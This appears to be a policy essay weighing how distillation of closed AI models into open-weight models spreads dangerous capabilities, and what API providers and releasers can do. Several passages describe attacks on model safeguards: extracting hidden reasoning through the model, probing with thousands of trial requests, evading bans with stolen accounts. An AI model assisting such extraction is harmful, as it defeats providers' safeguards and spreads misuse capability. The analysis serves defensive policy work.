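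Harm may not be proportional to the score, though. One wrong detail can make a set of instructions useless, so an attacker might get almost nothing from a model that scores 0.8 and a good deal from one that scores 1.5. Then nearly all the harm would depend on the teacher, even though most of the score would not. The harm would also depend on the weights, for the same reasons that the marginal risks added up to more than the total.

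### What the safeguards achieve

Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on permitted answers recovered 33.7%. The safeguards therefore removed about a third of the gain. A provider can fairly say that its refusals made the open model less dangerous than it might have been, but its product still contributed to the danger.

Permitted answers from Claude 4 Opus helped Llama more than openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so having a better teacher model outweighed the protection from its safeguards. If this pattern holds for later models, a provider could keep its safeguards equally strict and still contribute more to the risk with each release.

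Kaunismaa and colleagues also used a version of Claude behind filters that Anthropic had designed against this kind of misuse. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap after training on its answers, and 47.2% after training on answers from a similar Claude model without the filters. The comparison is rough because the filters refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions in the usual set, so the two sets of questions differed. It still shows that filters can badly hinder honest chemists and fail to catch someone distilling the model.

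### How far to trust the chemistry results

Eight tasks in one field is a small sample, and the tests measured written answers. Nobody checked whether a person could have used them.

Another closed model, from Google, did most of the grading. Human experts compared 120 pairs of answers on four of the tasks, and the automated grader agreed with them 88% of the time, but always picking the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time. The grader also marked answers down for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had inserted.

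An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught about a tenth of the inserted mistakes. It put the larger Llama's recovery at 61.5% instead of 38.8%, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the result is more reliable, because on both measures all four open models gained more from Claude's answers than from textbooks or their own answers.

Four of the six researchers worked at Anthropic, which wants governments to act against distillation. However, the paper also shows a weakness in Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company had less reason to publicize.

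A bigger problem is that the models date from 2024 and 2025, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since. A 2026 open model may already have much of the capability that Llama gained from training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs, while a 2026 closed model has more capability to transfer. The experiment can't show which change matters more.

### Dangerous skills from unrelated answers

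The benefit to Llama fell quickly as the training material moved away from the subject of the test. Permitted answers on the closest subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, but answers on three more distant scientific subjects recovered only 7% to 17%. Those answers had a similar style and length, which makes it less likely that Llama had merely picked up Claude's confident style and fooled the grader.

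Anthropic found in September that distillation can pass on dangerous skills through exchanges that contain little about them, which is evidence for the opposite view. The company attributes this to distillation capturing a model's general reasoning ability, which affects performance on nearly every task.

Anthropic did not say which models it used, how much data they trained on, or how they scored. It also did not say how well the student performed before distillation, so readers cannot tell how much the teacher added.

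The two findings may be compatible. Even 1% of a collection as large as Alibaba's alleged one would be about 1.5 million exchanges, so "little" biology could still mean far more than Kaunismaa and colleagues used. Another difference is that their main teacher model gave ordinary answers, whereas the distillers in Anthropic's account wanted the step-by-step reasoning that newer models produce before they answer.

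The disagreement affects how much responsibility a provider bears. If a model that learns general reasoning also gains dangerous skills, a provider that sold only programming help could still have contributed to a biological weapon. If the steep decline that Kaunismaa and colleagues found also holds for large collections, the provider's contribution comes mostly from answers close to a dangerous subject, and the provider is much less responsible.

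Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, repeated the concern about biology and hacking, but the scores that 许 (2026) reports from it in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, are for programming. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Training on full reasoning instead of summaries therefore added 8.6 points. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't calculate the total gain from training on Claude's outputs.

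*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar difference. Students trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries. OpenAI is concerned that these skills carry over to attacks. O'Shei reports no scores for the students and no test of whether they became better attackers.

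### Epoch AI's measurements

Most other measurements of distillation concern harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, all distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
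| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The teacher was the same throughout, so the differences between students come from the open models. The smallest student scored 44 points below the largest on AIME, but only 10 points below it on MATH. How much the open model matters therefore appears to depend on the skill, and a single percentage is unlikely to hold for chemistry, hacking and other skills. The table has no scores for the Qwen models before training, so it can't be used to calculate the gap recovered.

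Epoch AI also estimated how much computing power the teacher saved. On GPQA, the students matched models initially trained with several times more computing power. On MATH, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch AI found such a large difference suspicious and looked at broader sets of tests. The evidence there was patchy, and Epoch AI thinks it weakly suggests a several-fold saving, probably too little to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

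That estimate is for matching a closed model's overall capability, which matters to a commercial rival. Epoch AI notes that the savings can be much larger for someone who wants only a narrow skill. This applies to a person seeking help with one kind of attack, so the average for commercial models may understate how much distillation helps with misuse.

The gap between open and closed models limits how much a closed teacher can add. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general ability. If distillation closed 38.8% of that gap, it would add about 3 points, or roughly a month and a half of progress. This is only an illustration, since the percentage comes from old models and a chemistry test. The estimate also applies only to the most capable open models, not to the small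 ones a hobbyist would retrain.

### Why nobody has isolated the effect on commercial models

CNAS explains that measuring distillation's effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. Outside analysts have neither the original model nor the developer's other training data, and the distilled data is scattered across the American companies that supplied it. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date quickly, because developers now use closed models to clean data and grade answers as well as to produce examples.

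Comparing finished models doesn't show how much of their ability came from distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on tests of abstract puzzles. Their developers could have produced this pattern by distilling programming skills, or simply by concentrating on work that customers pay for.

CNAS still thinks the effect is large, partly because successful companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is reasonable evidence that distillation is commercially useful, but little evidence of its effect on weapons capabilities.

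CNAS's argument from quantity is weaker. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed, "by orders of magnitude", the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. A third would be only about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek itself accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, it collected less than 4 billion tokens.

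Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate distillation from other causes of a model's ability. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire says the White House attributes K3's ability both to banned American chips in Thailand and to illicit distillation. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how good K3 would have been with only one of them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list other ways Chinese developers draw on American work, including espionage and purchased training environments. They could call distillation's influence on Chinese models only "plausibly significant".

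These obstacles are much smaller when a stranger retrains a model that is already public. Researchers can measure this situation most easily, even though it is the one where responsibility is hardest to assign. The starting weights are available to everyone, fine-tuning costs far less than building a large model, and a researcher can train one copy with the teacher's answers and another without them. Kaunismaa and colleagues did roughly this.

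### Reasons to expect a small effect

Several people who build models think outsiders exaggerate what distillation does. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, calls the effect "oversold". It argues that a teacher model's answers mostly give the student model a good start. The big improvements come later, it says, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked.

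CNAS replies, in effect, that the starting point affects all later training, because a student model that can already solve harder problems learns more from reinforcement learning. The Zyphra researcher thinks getting started is rarely what holds a developer back. The best evidence for the researcher's view is that DeepSeek successfully, though less efficiently, trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning to start from.

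This argument probably applies better to hacking than to chemistry, because a computer can check whether an attack on practice software succeeded but not whether instructions for making a chemical would work in a laboratory. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited, since a stronger model's successful hacking attempts brought no real improvement.

Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a model moves into a field where it is weak, such as advanced physics. Interconnects had earlier described the benefits as "very jagged". The benefit could easily be large in a dangerous subject in which an open model has had little training.

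Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers building open reasoning models have struggled to make use of the strongest ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues, by contrast, found steady improvement with each new teacher. But they used one simple round of training, which is closer to an amateur's project. Lambert is describing a longer process, closer to a large laboratory's, in which examples from a teacher have to fit with many later steps.

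In a later study, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models to reason about finance using answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger Chinese model. The students improved and did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship, but a model trained on its own answers reached the same score as one trained on DeepSeek's. In chemistry, by contrast, Llama had gained little or nothing from training on its own answers.

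Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that offers its own finance models, so the result suits their business. It is still plausible, because a model that already has enough financial knowledge may need only training in how to apply it, while a model that lacks the chemistry has to get it from another source. Before blaming an API provider for what a student model can do, an investigator would want to repeat the training with the student's own answers and see how much of the danger remained.

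## What each side can do to prevent it, and at what cost

API providers can make distillation slower and more expensive, and releasers can make their weights a worse starting point for it. Neither side has a measure known to stop a distiller who needs only a little data. Most measures also burden honest users, which matters if the duty to prevent the harm should fall on whoever can do so with the least burden overall.

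### Checking customers and closing accounts

Resellers use false identities and stolen payment cards, so an email address and a working card prove little about a customer. A provider could ask for more proof, but honest customers would lose time and privacy. The extra checks would also fail when a reseller uses a real company's stolen login, which Anthropic reported in September 2026 was common.

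Closing accounts works only if the provider does it quickly. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shut down tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

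Fast bans are a serious obstacle to a company copying a leading model, but a minor one to somebody who wants a thousand answers and may never attract attention. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. At that pace, an account banned after two hours would produce about 70 exchanges. By this rough calculation, repeating the whole campaign of 151 million exchanges would take more than 2 million accounts, while collecting as many answers as *s1* used would take about 15.

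Providers find large campaigns by looking at many accounts together. CNAS lists signs such as high volume, similar requests from different accounts, and a sudden move to a newly launched model. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing one reseller's accounts can therefore disrupt several distillers at once, but shared accounts also make it harder to tell who ran a campaign.

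### Withholding the model's reasoning

Distillers value a model's step-by-step reasoning because it shows a student model how to reach an answer, so many American developers hide that reasoning or show only a summary. In Anthropic's October tests, a student trained on summaries scored 8.6 points lower than one trained on full reasoning, but it still solved most of the programming tasks.

The distillers have responded by trying to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes one such effort, which OpenAI traced back to the first week of July. The operators worked through the model itself, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations, so ordinary computer security would not have been enough to stop them.

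OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and action against accounts. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

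That is a large improvement, but an internal test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. A low success rate is also less reassuring if distillers can keep trying. Anthropic describes one laboratory that made more than 12,000 trial requests. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A provider can treat repeated attempts as evidence of distillation, and Anthropic now puts stricter limits on accounts that make them.

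It is less clear how long the benefit of hiding reasoning lasts once a distiller has some data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once the student model is trained further. OpenAI's results are more encouraging, because students trained on exact reasoning still did better than those trained on summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning, although a large laboratory would do much more.

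This protection burdens honest developers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that customers' software must now return Claude's encrypted reasoning with the unaltered conversation. Some legitimate products have to change to comply. A developer can let the system discard the reasoning instead, but Claude may then use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

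O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning for safety reasons. When a model works through a long task on its own, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. If the provider hides the reasoning to prevent distillation, a bad process may run for longer before anyone notices. The provider can still read the reasoning and check for problems, but it knows less than the customer about the task's purpose.

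### What a 99% reduction measures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping people make biological weapons.

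The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate of what distillers extracted on its platform. If some distillers became better at hiding, the estimate would fall even if they kept collecting data. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections together, and does not know how long the results will last.

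Even an accurate figure for the data taken would not show how much danger was prevented. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collects, so reducing collection should help. But quantity and capability are only loosely related. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", since researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. If a student learns most of what it needs from the first few thousand examples, removing 99% of a very large collection may change little.

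The new protections also focus on hidden reasoning. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the Llama models became more dangerous by training on Claude's ordinary answers to questions it did not refuse. A provider could therefore protect its model's reasoning perfectly and still sell answers that make other models more dangerous.

This narrow focus probably helps explain the system's low false-positive rate, which Anthropic puts below 0.1%. Honest customers rarely have a reason to seek protected reasoning, whereas students and chemists often ask harmless chemistry questions. In the earlier example of a million customers, a rate of 0.1% would cut the number of honest people flagged from about 10,000 to about 1,000, still far more than the ten distillers.

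Some honest customers also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Since 24 September, it has charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude answers, in categories where it measures false positives below 0.1%.

### The Zhipu case and the weakest provider

Anthropic's best example of the harm from distillation also shows the limits of what one company can do to prevent it. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models while building GLM-5.3. By Anthropic's count, Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. When the stronger safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model hindered it, Zhipu allegedly turned to models with weaker safeguards.

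This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and could see its requests but not its training. If the account is right, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but may have done little for the public, because Zhipu found another model to distill.

One provider's stronger defences may not lower the score a distiller can reach, because the distiller can use another provider's model. Suppose an open model scores 40. Provider A's model scores 90, and its defences let distillation close only 10% of the gap between the two. Provider B's model scores 80, but its weaker defences let distillation close 40% of the gap. A distiller would choose B, because it can raise the open model's score to 56 with B and only 45 with A. If A spends heavily to stop distillation of its model entirely, the distiller can still reach 56 with B. If B instead improves its defences to match A's original ones, the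 best score the distiller can reach falls to 45.

Protection against distillation is only as strong as the defences of the weakest provider whose model is worth copying. This gives the leading companies an interest in their rivals' security, and it supports IAPS's proposal for minimum defensive standards. Without such standards, a provider that takes precautions bears their cost, while one that doesn't keeps the distiller as a paying customer.

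The weak point can also be another model from the same company. Anthropic restricts customers from moving sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. It introduced the latest protections first for new accounts, where it sees the most distillation, and applied them to every API account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Even if every closed provider improved its defences, distillers could still use models those providers don't control. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. If the model is open-weight, they don't need an account. By Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December, so perfect defences at every closed provider would still leave distillers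 with a model roughly three months behind to learn from. That delay may be worth having, especially if a dangerous capability appears during those months, but the benefit would be temporary.

### What cloud companies and resellers can see

CNAS explains that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts another company's closed model, the cloud company holds evidence of distillation that the model's developer may never see. Cloud companies find this evidence hard to use because they sell privacy as a main benefit, and their promises to customers may limit how they use the records, even internally. CNAS adds that separate teams usually handle security, abuse and sales, so there may be no one who combines the evidence.

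Routing services such as OpenRouter and Eden AI stand between the host and software developers, giving the developers a single connection to many companies' models and picking whichever offers the best price or performance for each request. The host may therefore see one large, respectable customer in place of thousands of unknown ones. The unauthorised resellers sell a way around the model developer's restrictions, so they know that their customers want to avoid them.

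Often, therefore, one company knows who is asking and a different company can recognise distillation. Pooling the evidence would help, but CNAS notes that legal limits and privacy requirements stop developers from sharing live information with one another. Anthropic does pass some findings to industry partners and the authorities after it disrupts a campaign.

A defence applied where the model runs can get around the visibility problem, because it works without knowing who the customer is. Anthropic's new rules for handling reasoning apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic, and they make the reasoning harder to collect even when Anthropic can't identify the distiller. The rules can't protect ordinary answers, because every customer has to be able to read those.

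### Vetted access to sensitive science

Providers can limit detailed answers on dangerous subjects to people whose identity and institution they have checked. Anthropic argues for this in biology. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic's filters worked well on the subjects they were designed to restrict. But a growing range of other material is useful to both honest and malicious scientists, and a filter based only on the question can't distinguish between them.

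Vetting scientists looks promising against distillation if Kaunismaa and colleagues are right about where the danger comes from. Their student model gained much less from answers on distant sciences than from answers on the subject closest to the dangerous skills, so a provider that gave the closest answers only to vetted scientists might remove between half and four-fifths of the gain. If dangerous skills instead come mostly from general reasoning, as Anthropic's own research suggests, vetting chemists and biologists would achieve much less.

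A lab can go further and restrict access to a whole model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. This is weak evidence that restriction works, since distillers may have preferred an easier target, and hobbyists got into one of Anthropic's restricted models. Restriction also keeps the model from most of the people who would have used it well.

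Vetting would still help many honest scientists. The filters in the chemistry experiment refused almost every harmless question in the usual set, so approved chemists would gain access they now lack. The burden would fall mostly on students, amateurs and researchers at institutions the provider doesn't recognise. Anthropic also thinks vetting must come with some data retention, to catch approved users who misuse their access, and this conflicts with the privacy that cloud customers pay for.

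### Testing open weights with a closed model's answers

A developer loses most of its options once it publishes a model's weights, so its best measures come before release. It can test for distillation risk by training its model on answers from the best closed model and measuring what the trained model can do. OpenAI did a little of this for gpt-oss, using its own models as teachers.

Most developers that release open weights don't own such a teacher. They would have to buy answers from a competitor whose terms generally forbid using outputs to build a rival model, and it may be unclear whether a safety test counts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Chinese companies, which develop the strongest open-weight models, so those companies can't legitimately run this test with Claude. They couldn't follow a rule requiring it unless Anthropic cooperated.

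Closed providers could solve this by licensing their outputs for testing, or by letting a neutral laboratory hold both models. The computing would cost little compared with building a large model. But the provider would be helping a competitor get its product approved, and a bad result would embarrass both companies.

Testing also prevents nothing unless the releaser is willing to act on the result, and a pass is no longer valid once a stronger teacher model appears. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the danger was growing, but once the weights are public, the releaser can only warn people, improve its next model, or ask the providers to restrict the answers that caused the problem.

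### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Releasers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues, who survey 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, consider this one of the more promising safeguards. Users can switch off a filter supplied with the weights or remove refusals by fine-tuning, but it is harder to get dangerous knowledge from a model that never learned it.

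Filtering data has significantly reduced what some models know about biological risks. It seems to last best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and to work poorly for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

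Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and then have to start again. Filters must also work in many languages, and nobody yet knows whether larger models need stricter ones.

Hacking is an especially difficult subject because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

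Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest presumably came from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Ordinary users seem to have lost little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model on Raschka's index in December.

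Filtering the training data is a good defence against someone who only removes the model's refusals, because the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. It is weaker against someone who distills from a good teacher model, which can supply what the releaser left out. For skills that a computer can check, including many in hacking, practice may also restore some of the lost ability without a teacher.

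### Resisting retraining and releasing in stages

Some researchers are trying to build open models that resist harmful retraining. Since distilling into released weights is a kind of retraining, this would in principle address the problem more directly than anything else a releaser can do. Casper and colleagues caution that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently burdensome.

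Making an open model harder to retrain may be enough to stop a hobbyist, though not a well-funded laboratory. But one successful team may be enough to defeat the defence, since it can publish the result. Such defences also conflict with the purpose of open weights, which people download largely to retrain. A defence that can't distinguish dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry would frustrate pharmaceutical researchers too.

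In a staged release, a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it is satisfied. During the first stage, it has the powers of an API provider and can still decide not to publish. But it also has the same exposure to distillation, since outsiders can start distilling the new model into other open models while its weights are still private.

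Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. That would be enough time to notice an obvious fault, but probably not enough for outsiders to distil several closed models into it and test the results carefully. A longer wait would allow better tests but delay everyone who wanted the weights sooner.

### How the two sides' measures combine

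The formula used earlier gives a rough idea of how much of each side's effort survives distillation. A student that starts at *b* and closes a share *s* of the gap to a teacher at *T* reaches

*b* + *s*(*T* − *b*) = (1 − *s*)*b* + *sT*.

If filtering lowers *b*, the student's score before distillation, by 10 points, its final score falls by 10(1 − *s*) points, where *s* is the share of the gap that distillation closes. The final score falls by 6 points when distillation closes 40% of the gap and by 2 points when it closes 80%.

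API defences work by lowering *s*. In the chemistry experiment, the closed model's safeguards removed about a third of the gain, so suppose a provider's defences reduce *s* from 40% to about 27%. The starting scores below are invented. The open model starts at 40, and filtering reduces that to 30.

| Measures in place | Student's score with a teacher at 60 | Student's score with a teacher at 90 |
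|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Filtering by the releaser | 42 | 54 |
| Defences by the API provider | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Both | 38 | 46 |

The releaser's filtering saves 6 points with either teacher. The API provider's defences save less than 3 points with the weaker teacher and almost 7 with the stronger one, because there is more to protect. As closed models improve, the provider's precautions become more valuable relative to the releaser's.

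Using both measures reduces the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, because a distiller who can extract less from the teacher is also less able to replace what the releaser left out. Asking only the party with the less burdensome measure to act could therefore miss part of the benefit.

The example assumes that filtering doesn't change the share of the gap that distillation closes, but it may well change it. A student that lacks only basic facts might recover them quickly, and less than 6 points of the saving would remain. A student that lacks the background to understand a teacher's answers might learn less from them.

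The costs are harder to compare, because they fall on different people and few companies have published figures.

| Measure | Who pays | What is known to work | What can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | API provider; customers who lose privacy or a legitimate account | Obstructs very large campaigns; much weaker against small purchases | Provider can relax the checks but can't retrieve answers already collected |
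| Withholding reasoning | Developers, who must change software and can see less of what a model is doing | Lowered a student's score by 8.6 points on one programming test; further training may reduce the benefit | Provider can show the reasoning again |
| Vetted access to sensitive science | Researchers without a recognised institution | Promising if the chemistry results hold for newer models | Provider can widen or narrow access |
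| Shared records among providers, clouds and routing services | Customers who paid for privacy | Would connect scattered evidence; the effect is unmeasured | Companies can stop sharing but can't recall what they shared |
| Testing open weights with distilled data | Releaser, with the closed provider's cooperation | Can reveal danger from current teachers, but not future ones | Releaser can still withhold the weights after a bad result |
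| Filtering training data | Releaser; users who lose useful knowledge | Reduced biological knowledge in some models; cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 points | Distillers can train some of the knowledge back in |
| Resistance to retraining | Releaser; users who want to adapt the model | Can raise the cost of tampering; enough retraining defeats it | Anyone with enough data and computing power can undo it |
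| Staged release | Users who have to wait | Gives the releaser time to find problems | Everything until the weights are public, and nothing afterwards |

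## Whether distillation weakens the case for restricting open weights or for trusting closed APIs

Distillers can get around most of the measures that releasers and API providers have tried. Distillation therefore weakens the claim that closed models keep their capabilities contained. It does much less damage to the case for restricting open weights, which means keeping the weights of some new models private, by law or by choice. It also doesn't show that offering a powerful model through a closed API is as risky as publishing its weights.

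### Whether restricting new open models is pointless

The argument against restriction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable open-weight models are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Anyone can make these models more capable by training them on a closed model's answers.
3. Therefore, withholding the weights of new models would not keep dangerous capabilities out of public hands.

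People usually make a simpler version of this argument. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reports the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Distillation seems to give the outlaws a way to keep up even if developers stopped publishing new weights.

Both premises are broadly true, but the conclusion depends on two more. The first is that an old open model becomes about as dangerous as a new one when someone trains both on the same answers. The second is that distillers can still use strong teacher models after the restriction begins.

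The formula used earlier helps to test whether old models would do. If distillation closes a share *s* of the gap to the teacher, and the old and new models start at *b*₁ and *b*₂, the new model finishes ahead by

(1 − *s*)(*b*₂ − *b*₁).

Restriction preserves this difference. In the invented example below, the old model starts at 40, the new one at 60, and the teacher scores 90.

| Share of the gap closed | Old model reaches | New model reaches | Difference |
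|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 40% for both | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| 80% for both | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| 25% for the old model, 39% for the new | 52.5 | 71.7 | 19.2 |

The argument against restriction is strong in the third row, where distillation closes most of the gap and the student's starting point hardly matters. The last row uses the shares that Kaunismaa and colleagues measured when they trained a small and a large Llama model on Claude's answers. If a better model also learns more from the same answers, restriction keeps nearly all its value. The two Llama models differed mainly in size, not age, so they are only a rough guide to how old and new models would compare.

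People who build commercial products don't seem to think old models would serve them as well as new ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which wants more American open models, predicts that if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their strongest models, Western products built on the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. This may not apply to criminals, because companies are supposed to obey the terms that forbid training on GPT's or Claude's answers, and a criminal would ignore them.

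A higher score also doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose distillation closes 40% of the gap for both models in the example. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50, both reach that threshold, and withholding the new one achieves nothing. If the threshold is 70, only the new one reaches it. The argument against restriction can therefore hold for skills that public models can already reach with a teacher's help but fail for more demanding ones.

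Distillers who need only a little data can probably still get it from closed models, since account bans and hidden reasoning mostly obstruct large campaigns. A company that needs millions of answers has a harder time, and may fall back on the newest open-weight model as its teacher. A restriction on new open weights would keep the best open teacher at its present level while closed models improved, which would make API defences more effective.

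### Waiting for a disaster, and acting alone

Alexander is neutral about open weights and would rather wait than campaign for restrictions. He expects governments to panic and ban open models after the first serious hacking incidents or a small biological attack, well before anything worse happens. He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes first.

Distillation is another reason to doubt the plan of waiting until public models are dangerous before banning new releases. The models already released would stay in circulation, and people could keep improving them by training them on the outputs of newer models. If a restriction is worth having at all, distillation makes it more valuable to impose it early.

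Lambert (2026) makes a better objection to restricting open weights, though it has little to do with distillation. In *6 months to live for open models*, he argues that an American ban would do little for safety if the same models remained available in China, where a bad actor could easily get them. He thinks only a global agreement could limit the progress of open models.

The December rankings support his argument. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 323. If Amazon had kept Ergo private, the best starting point available to a distiller would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro.

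A wider agreement may be possible. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to the country's advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei says that safety testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because doing so is in its interest. In a commentary for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum similarly proposes testing standards and agreed red lines for both the US and China. A shared test could lead developers in both countries to withhold the same kinds of model, though neither proposal would ban open weights.

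### Whether closed APIs deserve less trust

The argument against trusting closed APIs goes like this:

1. People trust closed models partly because the provider keeps control of what they can do.
2. A distiller can move some of a closed model's capability into an open model, using answers that the provider permits.
3. The provider has no control over the resulting model.
4. Therefore, offering a model through a closed API is no safer than publishing its weights.

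The premises support a more modest conclusion, that a closed model isn't contained. To show that an API is no safer than open weights, one would also have to show that as much capability escapes through the API as would escape through published weights. Distillation supports the narrower warning in the July letter led by Nvidia, against "assuming that closed systems are safer by default".

Suppose a closed model scores *T* = 90 and the best open model scores *b* = 60. If the company publishes its weights, everyone gets a model that scores 90. If it sells only API access and distillation closes *s* = 40% of the gap, the public gets a model that scores 72. Keeping the weights private therefore withholds 18 points, or (1 − *s*)(*T* − *b*). A distiller who could close the whole gap would reduce this to zero, as in the case of restricting new open models.

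The provider also keeps some control over how much more distillers can extract. It can limit who uses the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. It can log requests, which let Anthropic count Alibaba's alleged exchanges, whereas Alibaba cannot count how many people have retrained Qwen for harmful purposes. It can also withdraw a model whose answers turn out to be dangerous, so that distillers get no more answers from it.

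This control is less valuable if a distiller publishes the retrained model. But keeping the closed model behind an API still delays the people who download the retrained one, which is usually weaker.

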